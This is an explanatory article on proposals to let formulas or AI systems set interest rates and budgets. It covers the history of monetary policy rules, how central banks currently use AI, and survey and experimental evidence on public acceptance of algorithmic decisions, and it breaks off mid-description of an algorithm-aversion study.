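# Why people want humans, not automated systems, to set interest rates and budgets

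## What automating economic policy would mean

Automating economic policy means letting a formula or a computer system set an interest rate, a tax or a public benefit without a person choosing each time. Governments already do this in small ways. In many countries, public pensions rise with prices each year without a minister choosing the amount. Automating interest rates has mostly remained a proposal. Economists have argued since the 1930s that monetary policy should follow a fixed rule, and Milton Friedman, the best known of them, said that a computer could do the central bank's job. Capable artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the proposal, and officials have responded that people must keep making these decisions.

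Some defenders of human control doubt that a machine would set interest rates and budgets well. Others would object even to a machine that decided perfectly, because nobody could question it or vote it out. Weighing these objections requires some knowledge of what officials now decide and how much of that work a machine would take over.

### What central banks and finance ministries decide

A central bank issues a country's money and sets a short-term interest rate, which is roughly what banks pay to borrow from each other overnight. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (Fed) sets this rate through the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a group of Fed governors and regional bank presidents that meets eight times a year. In September 2026 the committee raised the rate for the first time in three years, to between 3.75% and 4%, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI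 could reshape economy*. The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area.

Congress gave the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which together form its mandate. The Fed itself set the target of 2% inflation a year. The two goals can call for opposite actions. In May 2026, Fed governor Lisa Cook reported in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026) that inflation was 3.8% over the year to April and unemployment was 4.3%, and she saw elevated risks to both goals. High inflation was a reason to raise the interest rate, and a possible weakening of the job market was a reason to cut it. Cook favoured leaving it unchanged. A colleague with the same figures and the same mandate could have voted to raise it, because the mandate has no rule for weighing inflation against jobs.

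Central bank independence means the law protects these decisions from instruction by elected politicians. In the United States, the president nominates the Fed's governors and the Senate confirms them, but neither can order a change in the rate. The September 2026 rise was a small test of this independence because President Trump had loudly opposed it. The economist Adam Posen, speaking on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Banks in a Bind*, credited the committee with showing some independence by going ahead.

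The law does not keep politicians from applying pressure in private. *An Interview with Milton Friedman* (Taylor, 2001) records Friedman's memory of a meeting with President Nixon in about 1970. Nixon wanted Friedman to urge Fed chairman Arthur Burns to expand the money supply faster. Friedman warned that the only effect would be higher inflation after the election, and Nixon replied that they would worry about that once he had won.

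Finance ministries draft the budget, which sets out what the government will tax, spend and borrow, and a legislature has to approve it. Elected politicians are in charge throughout. A budget also has thousands of lines, each with people who gain or lose by it, whereas an interest rate decision is a single number. That is probably why most proposals for automation have been about central banks.

The division of responsibility between the two institutions has changed over time. The Nation's *The Federal Reserve's Growing Power* describes how, as deficits grew under President Reagan, Congress and the White House focused on limiting them and in effect left the Fed to steady the economy. Frederick Schultz, a vice chair of the Fed in those years, thought this was wrong and described the Fed's officials as "struggling to be the economic czars for the entire country".

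### How an interest-rate change reaches prices and jobs

When the Fed raises its rate, banks pay more to borrow short-term and charge more for mortgages, car loans and business credit. Some households then put off buying a house, and some firms put off building a plant. Businesses with fewer customers hire fewer people and find it harder to raise prices, and workers with fewer job openings find it harder to ask for higher wages. A rate cut has the opposite effects.

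Higher rates can also squeeze people who borrowed in the past and have no plans to borrow anything new. Mason points out in *Americans Owe Less Than They Used To* that old debts roll over, so a firm or household that has to refinance does so at the current rate.

In the standard account, which Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026) summarises, inflation rises when demand grows faster than the economy's capacity to produce, and higher interest rates bring the two back into line. But it is hard to tell whether a given bout of inflation is of this kind. If prices are rising because production is temporarily being reorganised, a higher rate may hold back the investment that would have solved the problem. Cook's speech gives the example of early 2026, when much of the inflation came from tariffs and from petrol prices during the conflict in Iran. In theory such shocks pass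 by themselves, but firms may build them into their pricing and workers into their wage claims, which makes the inflation persist.

A rate change takes a year or more to have its full effect, so the committee has to act on a forecast. Mint's *How AI could improve economic policymaking* notes that the data behind such forecasts is also delayed, since inflation readings arrive weeks after the fact and statisticians revise employment figures months later.

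To set interest rates, a central bank has to work out where the economy is now, forecast where it is going, weigh inflation against employment, and choose a rate. It can automate one of these tasks or all of them.

### Degrees of automation

The mildest form of automation is decision support, in which a system forecasts or recommends and people keep the formal decision. For example, a committee might receive a computer's inflation forecast or recommended interest rate before it debates and votes. If the members adopted the recommended rate at every meeting for ten years, the system would be setting policy in practice, even though the law had not changed.

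A fixed formula sets out in advance how a policy will respond to certain data, so nobody has to choose the policy each time the data change. Budgets contain many such formulas. When people lose their jobs in a recession, for example, spending on unemployment benefits rises without a new vote by the legislature. These formulas are easy to check because anyone with the data and a calculator can work out what policy the formula requires.

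With an optimising program, people specify the goal and leave the response to the computer. They state the goal as a loss function, a formula that scores outcomes by how far inflation and employment miss their targets. A simple one is:

Loss = (inflation − 2)² + w × (unemployment − 4)²

Here 4% stands for the lowest unemployment that the economy can sustain, and w is the weight on jobs. The program uses a model of the economy to forecast the results of different interest rates and picks the rate with the lowest loss. Suppose a low rate would lead to 3% inflation and 4% unemployment, and a high rate would lead to 2% inflation and 5.5% unemployment. If w is 1, the low rate has a loss of 1 and the high rate has a loss of 2.25, so the program picks the low rate. If w is 0.25, the low rate still has a loss of 1 but the high rate has a loss of about 0.56, so the program picks the high rate. The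 forecasts are the same in both cases, so whoever set w determined which rate the program picked.

An AI agent would have more discretion than a formula. It might be given a mandate in ordinary words, access to statistics, news and survey reports, and the authority to set the interest rate. It would decide which evidence to look at and how to weigh it, without weights written down beforehand. No central bank does this, but the components exist. *What Would Greenspan or Volcker Say Today?* (Foster, 2026) describes a tool that Mickey Fortune, a business student at the University of Virginia, built with Anthropic's Claude model. Fortune used transcripts of Fed meetings from 1976 to 2020 to imitate how seven past chairs, from Arthur Burns to Jerome Powell, would answer policy questions today. The tool has no authority, but it is based on the premise that different chairs would answer the same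 question differently, so it imitates personal judgment, which no formula contains.

The Fed has experimented with AI agents in another part of its work, monitoring risks to the financial system. Cook describes an event where staff from the Board in Washington and all 12 regional Reserve Banks built systems that chose their own methods of analysis and finished complex tasks with little human help. In the designs Cook found most promising, several agents had to consider contrary views and confer before reaching a conclusion, which researchers could then check.

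In all of these forms people still choose the goal, but that could change too. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in 2024, preferred to let financial markets guide monetary policy, arguing that traders will use any AI that forecasts well and that market prices will come to reflect its insights. But he thought an AI might be more useful for working out what the central bank should aim for, which markets cannot do. He added that the AI systems of the time were very far from capable of it.

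### The proposals, from Simons to "Milton"

The debate about rules is much older than the debate about machines. Dellas and Tavlas (2016) trace it to a group of University of Chicago economists in the 1930s, led by Henry Simons, whose *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936) is the classic statement. Simons thought that business could not function well if owners constantly had to guess what the monetary authorities would do next, so he wanted a law that told the authorities what to do. He wavered between a law that would hold the quantity of money constant and one that would instruct officials to keep an index of wholesale prices stable. In either case, officials rather than machines would have carried out the law.

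Friedman took the argument to Congress in 1958, when he proposed to the Joint Economic Committee that the money supply should grow at a constant rate. The reasoning rests on an identity. Over any year,

money growth + growth in velocity = inflation + growth in output

where velocity is the number of times that the average dollar changes hands in purchases of goods and services. If velocity is steady and output grows by 3% a year, money growth of between 3% and 5% gives inflation of between 0% and 2%. No forecast is needed, and no committee either.

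Friedman held to this until the end of his life. In one of his last interviews, reproduced in *Mac or PC?* by the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw (2007), the Wall Street Journal asked him whether it would still be a good idea to have a computer run monetary policy. Friedman said yes, depending on the program. His would increase M2, a measure of money that includes cash, current accounts and most savings deposits, by 3% to 5% a year. He conceded that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better, but thought this would be rare. He believed a computer would prevent the disasters, and would have done far better than the Fed in the 1930s and in both world wars. He also objected that the present system's performance depended too much on the quality of the people in charge, and that it gave "a group of unelected people" enormous power.

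The identity shows that the plan depends on stable velocity. If velocity falls by 3% in a year while the computer adds its 4% to the money supply, total spending grows by only 1%, and an economy that could have grown by 3% gets falling prices or lost output. Friedman knew about the problem. In a 2000 interview with Taylor, he said that the relation between money and the size of the economy had broken down in the early 1990s. He also said that the Fed seemed to have replaced a bad thermostat with a good one at about that time. He was baffled as to how, and found it hard to believe that Alan Greenspan, the chairman, was the explanation.

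The interviewer, John Taylor of Stanford University, had by then produced the formula that most economists now mean when they speak of a policy rule. The Taylor rule, which dates from 1993, sets the interest rate directly and leaves the quantity of money out:

rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain, or less if the gap is negative. The first 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that Taylor assumed would keep the economy in balance. The second 2 is the inflation target. With inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, the rate is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5%. With inflation on target and no gap, the rate is 4%.

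Because inflation appears twice in the formula, the interest rate rises by one and a half percentage points when inflation rises by one, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. A central bank that raised its rate by only half a point for each point of inflation would make borrowing cheaper in real terms as inflation rose.

Applying the formula takes more judgment than it appears to. By Cook's figures for the spring of 2026, inflation was 3.8%, or 3.3% without food and energy prices. She regarded unemployment as in line with its sustainable rate, so the output gap can be set at zero. The Taylor rule then gives an interest rate of 6.7% using the first inflation measure and 5.95% using the second. Somebody has to choose between the measures, decide whether 2% is still the right balancing rate, and estimate the output gap, which cannot be observed. The FOMC's actual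 rate was well below both results, even after the September rise. That does not settle who was right, since Cook expected part of the inflation to fade without any rise. Taylor meant the formula to guide policymakers and did not want them to follow it mechanically.

The newest proposal drops that reservation. On 26 November 2026 the New York Times published "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots.", a guest essay by Sebastian Mallaby, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow and biographer of Greenspan. Its central claim, quoted in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (Fitzgerald, 2026), is that thanks to advances in AI "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come". Mallaby calls the system Milton. Fitzgerald, a technology investor who has been urging an algorithmic Fed on a blog since 2009, adopted the name.

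### Why a rule and a machine are different things

The name "Milton" can lead people to confuse binding policy to a rule with handing policy to a machine. A country can do either without the other. Friedman's computer was meant to carry out a rule, which almost any computer could have done.

| | Follows a rule fixed in advance | Chooses afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Simons's officials, under a law to keep prices stable | The FOMC today |
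| **A machine** | Friedman's computer, adding 3% to 5% to M2 each year | An AI agent that reads the data and picks a rate |

The right-hand column describes what economists call discretion, the freedom to choose again at each decision. They usually have people in mind, but an AI agent with authority over interest rates would have discretion too, and its owners might not be able to predict in March what it would do in June.

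Fixed rules and AI agents offer different benefits. Supporters of rules want predictability and protection from politics. *A reconsideration of the doctrinal foundations of monetary policy rules* (2021) finds that the Chicago economists wanted to limit the authorities' discretion to reduce uncertainty about policy, and that they judged rival rules partly by their simplicity and by how far they reduced political pressure. An AI agent is not simple, and it is predictable only if someone makes it so, but it can take in more evidence than a committee can read. Evidence that formulas work badly is therefore not a reason to reject an agent, and someone who distrusts AI in general could still support a formula that a clerk could apply.

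The same article contrasts the Chicago group with Irving Fisher, an earlier American economist whose framework left officials substantial discretion over how to set their instruments. An optimising program resembles Fisher's framework more than Friedman's plan, because people fix the goal in advance and the program chooses the rate.

Some of the firmest supporters of rules are uneasy about AI for this reason. In November 2026 the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* complained that the Fed's "fixation on AI opens the door to greater Fed subjectivity and discretion". The complaint was about policy based on AI's economic effects, rather than AI setting policy. Kevin Warsh, who had become the Fed's chairman earlier that year, had argued that AI would raise productivity and so justify lower interest rates. But credible estimates of the effect on productivity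 differ by about a factor of ten, so an official who bases a rate on one of them is making a personal choice. An AI agent that picked its own estimate from the same range would be making the same kind of choice.

### What central banks use now

By their own accounts, central banks use AI only to support decisions. The ECB has moved fastest among the large central banks, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). In a blog post of 21 April 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, four ECB economists (Arce, Klieber and colleagues) described the bank's main tool, a machine-learning model that has been part of its toolkit for preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022.

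The model is a quantile regression forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort past periods into groups according to indicators such as wage growth. It finds the past periods most like the present and uses the inflation that followed them to make its forecast. Because it keeps the whole spread of those outcomes, not just the average, it can also give a range. It draws on 60 variables, compared with a handful in the ECB's standard models for this task. Staff update it several times a quarter and compare its range with the official projection. If the projection is near or below the bottom of the range, inflation is likely to be higher than projected.

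In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range lay mostly or entirely above the projection for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food, and in both quarters the outcome was 0.2 percentage points above the projection. The projection was more accurate when it was closer to the middle of the range. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only four quarters and comes from a team that includes two of the model's developers. The model's output is an assessment of risk, and the Governing Council still has to decide what interest rate to set in response.

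Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, uses text assistants, document analysis and a model called MILA that evaluates the communications of euro-area central banks. Its president, Joachim Nagel, confirmed this in December 2025, according to Investor.bg.

The Fed's stated position is stricter. Cook said in May 2026 that the FOMC "is not using AI in developing or setting policy". But according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, the division that supports the committee on monetary policy has run a machine-learning model since September 2019 that estimates the probability of an economic event in the next twelve months. Since 2024 the same division has used AI to classify the tone of banks' earnings calls. Research staff apply similar tools to surveys of manufacturers and to the Beige Book, the Fed's regular collection of reports from local businesses. Cook's statement is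 compatible with the inventory if it covers only the committee's own deliberations, but is harder to reconcile with it if "developing" policy includes the staff's forecasts.

AI is routine elsewhere in the Fed. Governor Christopher Waller (2026) said in a February conference speech, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, that every Reserve Bank employee had access to approved AI tools and that using them was "not optional". Staff use the tools to summarise background papers for meetings, but Waller specified that these papers were unrelated to the FOMC. He listed "human accountability for decisions" among the safeguards.

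Warsh stated the principle more broadly on 16 November 2026, when he opened a Fed conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco. He spoke of "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy* quotes him as saying that machines that exceed human knowledge are still machines and do not replace "human judgment, morality, or responsibility". He added, "Humans are the designers and the builders, and humans must be the deciders."

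Warsh's speech was about AI in the economy at large. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) reports that he did not comment on interest rates, and Mallaby's essay did not appear until ten days later. Applied to the Fed, the sentence would rule out Milton but still allow a committee of people legally required to follow the Taylor rule, even though they would have very little left to decide.

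## What people say and choose when offered a machine

Warsh's view that humans must be the deciders is popular. In October 2026, about eight in ten American adults told the AP-NORC polling centre that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But someone could give that answer with rogue software or weapons in mind and still not object to a computer setting interest rates.

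A person may dislike AI in general, object to a machine that advises officials, or object only to a machine that makes the decision. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others, and only an objection to machines that decide counts directly against a proposal like Mallaby's. The research method also matters, because in some experiments people's earnings depend on what they choose, while survey answers have no such consequence.

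### Opinions of AI in general

Americans were pessimistic about AI in the autumn of 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good, though respondents divided almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Some 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That worry is about individuals, but it could easily extend to governments.

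*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found strong support for government regulation of AI in all seven countries it surveyed, including the United States, China, India and Germany. The survey covered 14,239 people in December 2025. When shown pairs of imaginary regulations, people chose those that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. But people can want AI regulated without wanting to keep it out of government.

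Questions about particular uses are more informative. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of American adults, about half of whom were more concerned than excited about AI. Even so, 74% thought AI should have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% in searching for financial crimes. But Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country, nearly as many as the 66% who did not want it judging whether two people could fall in love.

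The 60% could have chosen a small role for AI, so they were apparently rejecting its advice as well as its decisions. If they meant this literally, they would object to tools that central banks already use, such as the ECB's inflation model. Interest rates are also hard to place on Pew's list, because setting them requires a forecast, which resembles forecasting the weather, and a choice between inflation and jobs, which is closer to governing.

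### Polls that compare AI with people

The most relevant survey of trust is *Survey evidence on gen AI and households* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. It used a panel of American households that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York normally asks about inflation and jobs. In February 2024, 893 people on the panel answered questions about generative AI, which produces text and images. They rated their trust in AI tools compared with traditional services run by humans, from 1 (much less trust in AI) to 7 (much more), with 4 meaning equal trust. The average was well below 4 in every area. It was lowest in banking, public policy and health, and somewhat higher in education and information.

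Unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation for people's distrust of it. More than half of respondents had not used generative AI in the past year, and only one in ten rated their own knowledge of it at 5 or more out of 7. However, use varied much more than trust did. Among people with a college degree, 52% had used the tools, compared with 32% of those without one, yet education made little difference to how much they trusted AI compared with humans. Gender was an exception, as women both used AI less and trusted it less than men did.

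A bigger weakness is that "public policy" was one item in a list, so respondents had to imagine whether the AI would be drafting a leaflet or setting a tax. They were also thinking of the AI of early 2024, which was much less capable than today's.

Other polls seem to find the opposite. In a 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026). Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders in trust, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. Respondents did not have the same trust in the companies that build the chatbots.

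Some people would go further and give AI formal power. In late 2025 the Heartland Institute, an advocacy think tank, and the polling firm Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. The Christian Post's *Survey* reports that 41% of them, and 55% of the conservatives among them, supported giving an advanced AI system "authority to control public policymaking decisions". That is far more power than Mallaby's Milton would have, since Milton would control only the interest rate. But 35% also supported putting an AI in charge of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, and it is hard to believe that a third of young voters firmly want this. Heartland's researchers thought that young people were disillusioned with traditional institutions, and some respondents may have been expressing that disillusionment.

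They were probably not expressing enthusiasm for AI. In the ABC poll a year later, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, a larger share than among older Americans. Someone can think AI is doing harm and still think politicians would do worse.

Pew found that 60% of Americans rejected any role for AI in governing, while a Collective Intelligence Project survey found that 58% of people trusted chatbots more than politicians. The difference in what people were judging helps to explain these results. Pew's respondents were judging AI by itself, while the other survey's respondents were comparing it with elected representatives, so a low opinion of politicians was enough to produce the 58% result. People can also trust a chatbot more than a senator without wanting it to vote in the senator's place.

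### A machine that advises and a machine that decides

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that people tend to support AI when they think it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis. They are more sceptical when they think it replaces human judgment or threatens their rights. Nearly 60% of the studies were surveys, so the finding mostly reflects what people say.

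*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared responses to politicians and algorithms setting the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 volunteers from a German online panel read a short text about how the EU distributes its money, with a pie chart of the result. Only the closing paragraph of the text varied. One group read that EU politicians made the decision, as they do now. Another read about an algorithm that would decide alone, and a third about an algorithm that would propose a budget for politicians to pass. The text made clear that both arrangements with an algorithm were hypothetical.

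The volunteers then rated the process and the budget on five-point scales. Starke and Lünich wanted to measure perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to make binding decisions for them. The table gives the change in each rating compared with politicians deciding alone.

| Rating | Algorithm decides alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
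| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| I accept the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

These losses are modest on a five-point scale, but the budget was identical, so people can only have been reacting to who or what decided it. This is an example of algorithm aversion, a preference for a human decision-maker over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

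The volunteers also rated how automated each process was, from 1 to 5. They gave politicians alone 2.1, the algorithm alone 4.5 and the mixed arrangement 4.2. A final vote by humans was enough for them to accept the mixed arrangement's budget as readily as one that politicians had drawn up themselves, even though they thought the process was nearly as automated as the algorithm alone. On this evidence, a central bank committee that approved a computer's recommended interest rate at every meeting would keep most of its public acceptance.

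The vote did not restore the feeling that citizens had a say. Politicians alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 on this point, and adding an algorithm lowered the rating further.

The volunteers were better educated than the general population and took part because the subject interested them, so they may not represent Germans, let alone Europeans. They also answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Still, another survey from 2019 supports the same conclusion. Bischof's *A surprising number of people trust AI to make better policy decisions* reports that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. That may overstate the result. Starke and Lünich quote it as 25% being "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and someone could be somewhat in favour of this and want to keep the politicians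 too.

### Choices with money at stake

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) gave people a reason to choose carefully between a person and an algorithm. They recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through the University of Hamburg and paid them an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes. Players earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros in a grid and from a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The experimenters then paired the players and had each one choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, one player's choice was picked at random.

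The person was another participant, who received a flat €10 and whose only instruction was to be fair. The algorithm used a survey in which the experimenters had asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what would be fair in each situation. It picked each outcome with a probability equal to the share of people who had chosen it. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other had earned none, about 76% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were and 22% split them equally, so the algorithm chose those outcomes with the same probabilities.

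Over six rounds with different partners, players chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to want an algorithm mainly when a human might be biased. To test this, they asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred and revealed the answers in some sessions, because even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. Revealing the answers made almost no difference, with players choosing the algorithm 63% of the time without them and 64% with them.

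After the last round, the players saw the decisions and rated them on seven-point scales, and this time they preferred the humans. Adjusted for the tokens each player had gained or lost, satisfaction was about a quarter of a point higher with a human's decision than with the algorithm's. Players also rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer, but this result is less certain, because in a larger analysis that included people who had no choice of decision-maker, the gap fell by half and could have been due to chance.

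Consistency with a recognisable principle of fairness mattered more than who decided. Decisions that followed no such principle lowered satisfaction by 0.8 points and perceived fairness by 1.4, whether a human or the algorithm made them. They made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans', because the algorithm drew separate lots for luck, effort and talent. A better program could avoid this problem, but the quarter-point preference for humans remained after the researchers allowed for it.

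In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had people vote on a policy designed by a machine. Four players received coins in each round of a game. One player always received 10, and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A "referee" then shared out the fund.

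The players' earnings depended heavily on the referee's rule. If a rich player with 10 coins pays in 5, and three poor players each pay in their only 2 coins, the fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. An equal split gives everybody 4.4. A libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player paid in, so the rich player gets 8 and each poor player gets 3.2. A liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the share of their own coins that players gave up, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and each poor player about 5. That rule rewards the poor players' sacrifice, but the rich player would have done better to keep all 10 coins, which would have left much less to share.

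The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Its rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use for some final rounds that also earned them money.

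The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against the equal split, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule, though it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal groups. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to share out the fund as referees, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63% voted for the AI's rule over the referees' decisions.

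The voters did not know that one referee was a machine, because their screens labelled the two only "A" and "B". So the votes show that people liked how the AI shared out the money, but not that they would have accepted an AI in charge of it. Koster and colleagues wrote that their results do not imply support for "AI government". They saw their method as a way to design policies, and wanted elected representatives to remain responsible for carrying them out.

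### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what people knew when they gave their verdict.

| | Did they know about the machine? | Had they seen the outcome? | Which did they favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | Yes | Yes | Politicians, alone or advised by an algorithm |
| Chugunova and Luhan, choices | Yes | No | The algorithm, in 64% of choices |
| Chugunova and Luhan, ratings | Yes | Yes | Humans, by a quarter of a point |
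| Koster and colleagues | No | Yes | The AI's rule, with 63% of votes against human referees |

These results are compatible, because people may like a machine's policies when they don't know a machine made them, and like the idea of an algorithm before it has decided anything, but rate a particular decision lower when they know a machine made it. The penalty was small in both experiments that measured it, and a machine with clearly better results might overcome it.

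The experiments also differed in who the humans were. In Hamburg, the human alternative was a single stranger with no special skill or authority, while the algorithm represented the opinions of hundreds of people, so some players may have been choosing a crowd over an individual. The researchers found no link between players' attitudes to risk and their choice of the algorithm, which counts somewhat against this explanation. In the EU experiment, the humans were politicians with a recognised role in the budget. They were not popular, but replacing them removed one of the few links between voters and the decision.

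Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports a survey on several common decisions in which people chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time. Their answers depended strongly on cost, speed and accuracy. People would have chosen a faster or more accurate algorithm more often, so the average does not represent a fixed level of public support.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by repeating the DeepMind game and telling half of the groups which referee was the AI. If the AI's share of the vote fell well below 63% in those groups, people would be objecting to the machine itself. If the share stayed the same, the resistance in the EU experiment would probably have more to do with displacing politicians. A second test could let players in the Hamburg game choose between the algorithm and a referee they had elected.

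### Handing over the Fed's interest rate

For *Ad Machina* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked about 2,500 people in the United States in the summer of 2024 whether AI should set the Fed's interest rate. They suspected that the answers would depend on which party people associated with the Fed's chair. They could truthfully link Jerome Powell, the chair at the time, to either party because President Trump, a Republican, had first appointed him and President Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him.

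People who learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell supported AI more than those who learned that a president from their own party had. The researchers estimate that coming to see him as on the other side raises support for AI by over 45%. This estimate applies only to people whose view of Powell changed because of the information. The increase is relative to the starting level, so if support started at 20%, for example, a 45% rise would bring it to 29%, and most people would still be opposed.

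This experiment changed only the human alternative and kept the machine and its task the same, so it is strong evidence that people's view of automation depends on whom it would replace. Support for an algorithmic Fed could therefore change with the chairman. Trump chose Warsh, so by the same logic Democrats should now be readier than Republicans to replace the chairman with a machine, and the reverse would be true if a Democratic president chose the next one. Some of the present opposition may also be temporary, because people whose side controls the Fed have less reason to want it automated.

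Evidence about budgets and redistribution only partly applies to interest rates. There is no correct way to weigh inflation against jobs, just as there is none to divide the players' tokens. But setting interest rates also requires forecasting, and Chugunova and Luhan point out that people widely accept algorithms for prediction, so people may be more willing to automate interest rates than budgets.

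People's preferences may also depend on how widely a policy applies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Gesk and Leyer which found that citizens preferred AI for general policies, which affect most people without anyone applying for them, but preferred humans for specific cases, where a few people had asked for help. An interest rate is a general policy in this sense. However, the paper also cites a study by Ingrams and others in which people trusted humans more than machines on tax, so they may not welcome a machine for every policy that applies widely.

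The EU volunteers thought that citizens had almost no say in the budget, but they still gave lower ratings when an algorithm took over. People may care about a weak link to a decision more than their low ratings of it suggest. An algorithm could therefore damage perceived legitimacy at the Fed as much as in the EU budget, even though voters have a weaker link to central bankers, whom they do not elect, than to politicians.

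Direct experience is the hardest part of these experiments to reproduce with interest rates. The DeepMind players tried both referees for ten rounds, saw what they earned under each and then voted, all within about half an hour. Interest rates act far more slowly, and other events affect prices and jobs in the meantime. A country also could not try Milton and the FOMC side by side. Voters would have to choose on reputation, as the Hamburg students did, and later judge the decisions knowing that a machine had made them. If they reacted as the students did, they would like Milton less after its first decision than before it.

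## Distrust of algorithms: when it is an error

In the experiments on budgets and redistribution, people rated a decision lower when they knew a machine had made it. That could be prejudice, or it could be a sensible response to a decision-maker they had little reason to trust. Calling this "algorithm aversion" does not settle the question, because researchers use the term in two ways. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some reserve it for cases where the algorithm is recognisably better, while others apply it to any disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a "softer" form in which people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Most poll answers about AI in government take this softer form.

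Distrust of an algorithm is an error only if the person has reason to believe that the algorithm serves that person's own aims at least as well as a human would. Someone who has never seen the algorithm's record, or whose aims differ from the aims the algorithm was set, has no such reason. Suppose a program gives jobs a low weight and therefore picks a high interest rate. A voter who cares more about jobs would be right to prefer a committee that kept the rate low, however good the program's forecasts were.

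A person may also value having a human decide, whatever the results. If c is the extra loss she would accept for that, choosing the human makes sense when

expected loss with the human < expected loss with the algorithm + c

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion based on a dislike of choosing algorithms at all. A strong enough dislike would excuse any choice, so it should count only as far as the person would knowingly accept the loss from acting on it. Someone who only wants the more accurate forecaster, and has good evidence about which one that is, makes a mistake by picking the other. Experimenters try to catch this mistake by paying people for accuracy, so that refusing the better forecaster costs them money.

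### Harsher reactions to a machine's mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. For each of a series of real past students, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

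In a practice stage, one group made 15 predictions and saw how far off they were. Another group watched the model's predictions and its errors, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

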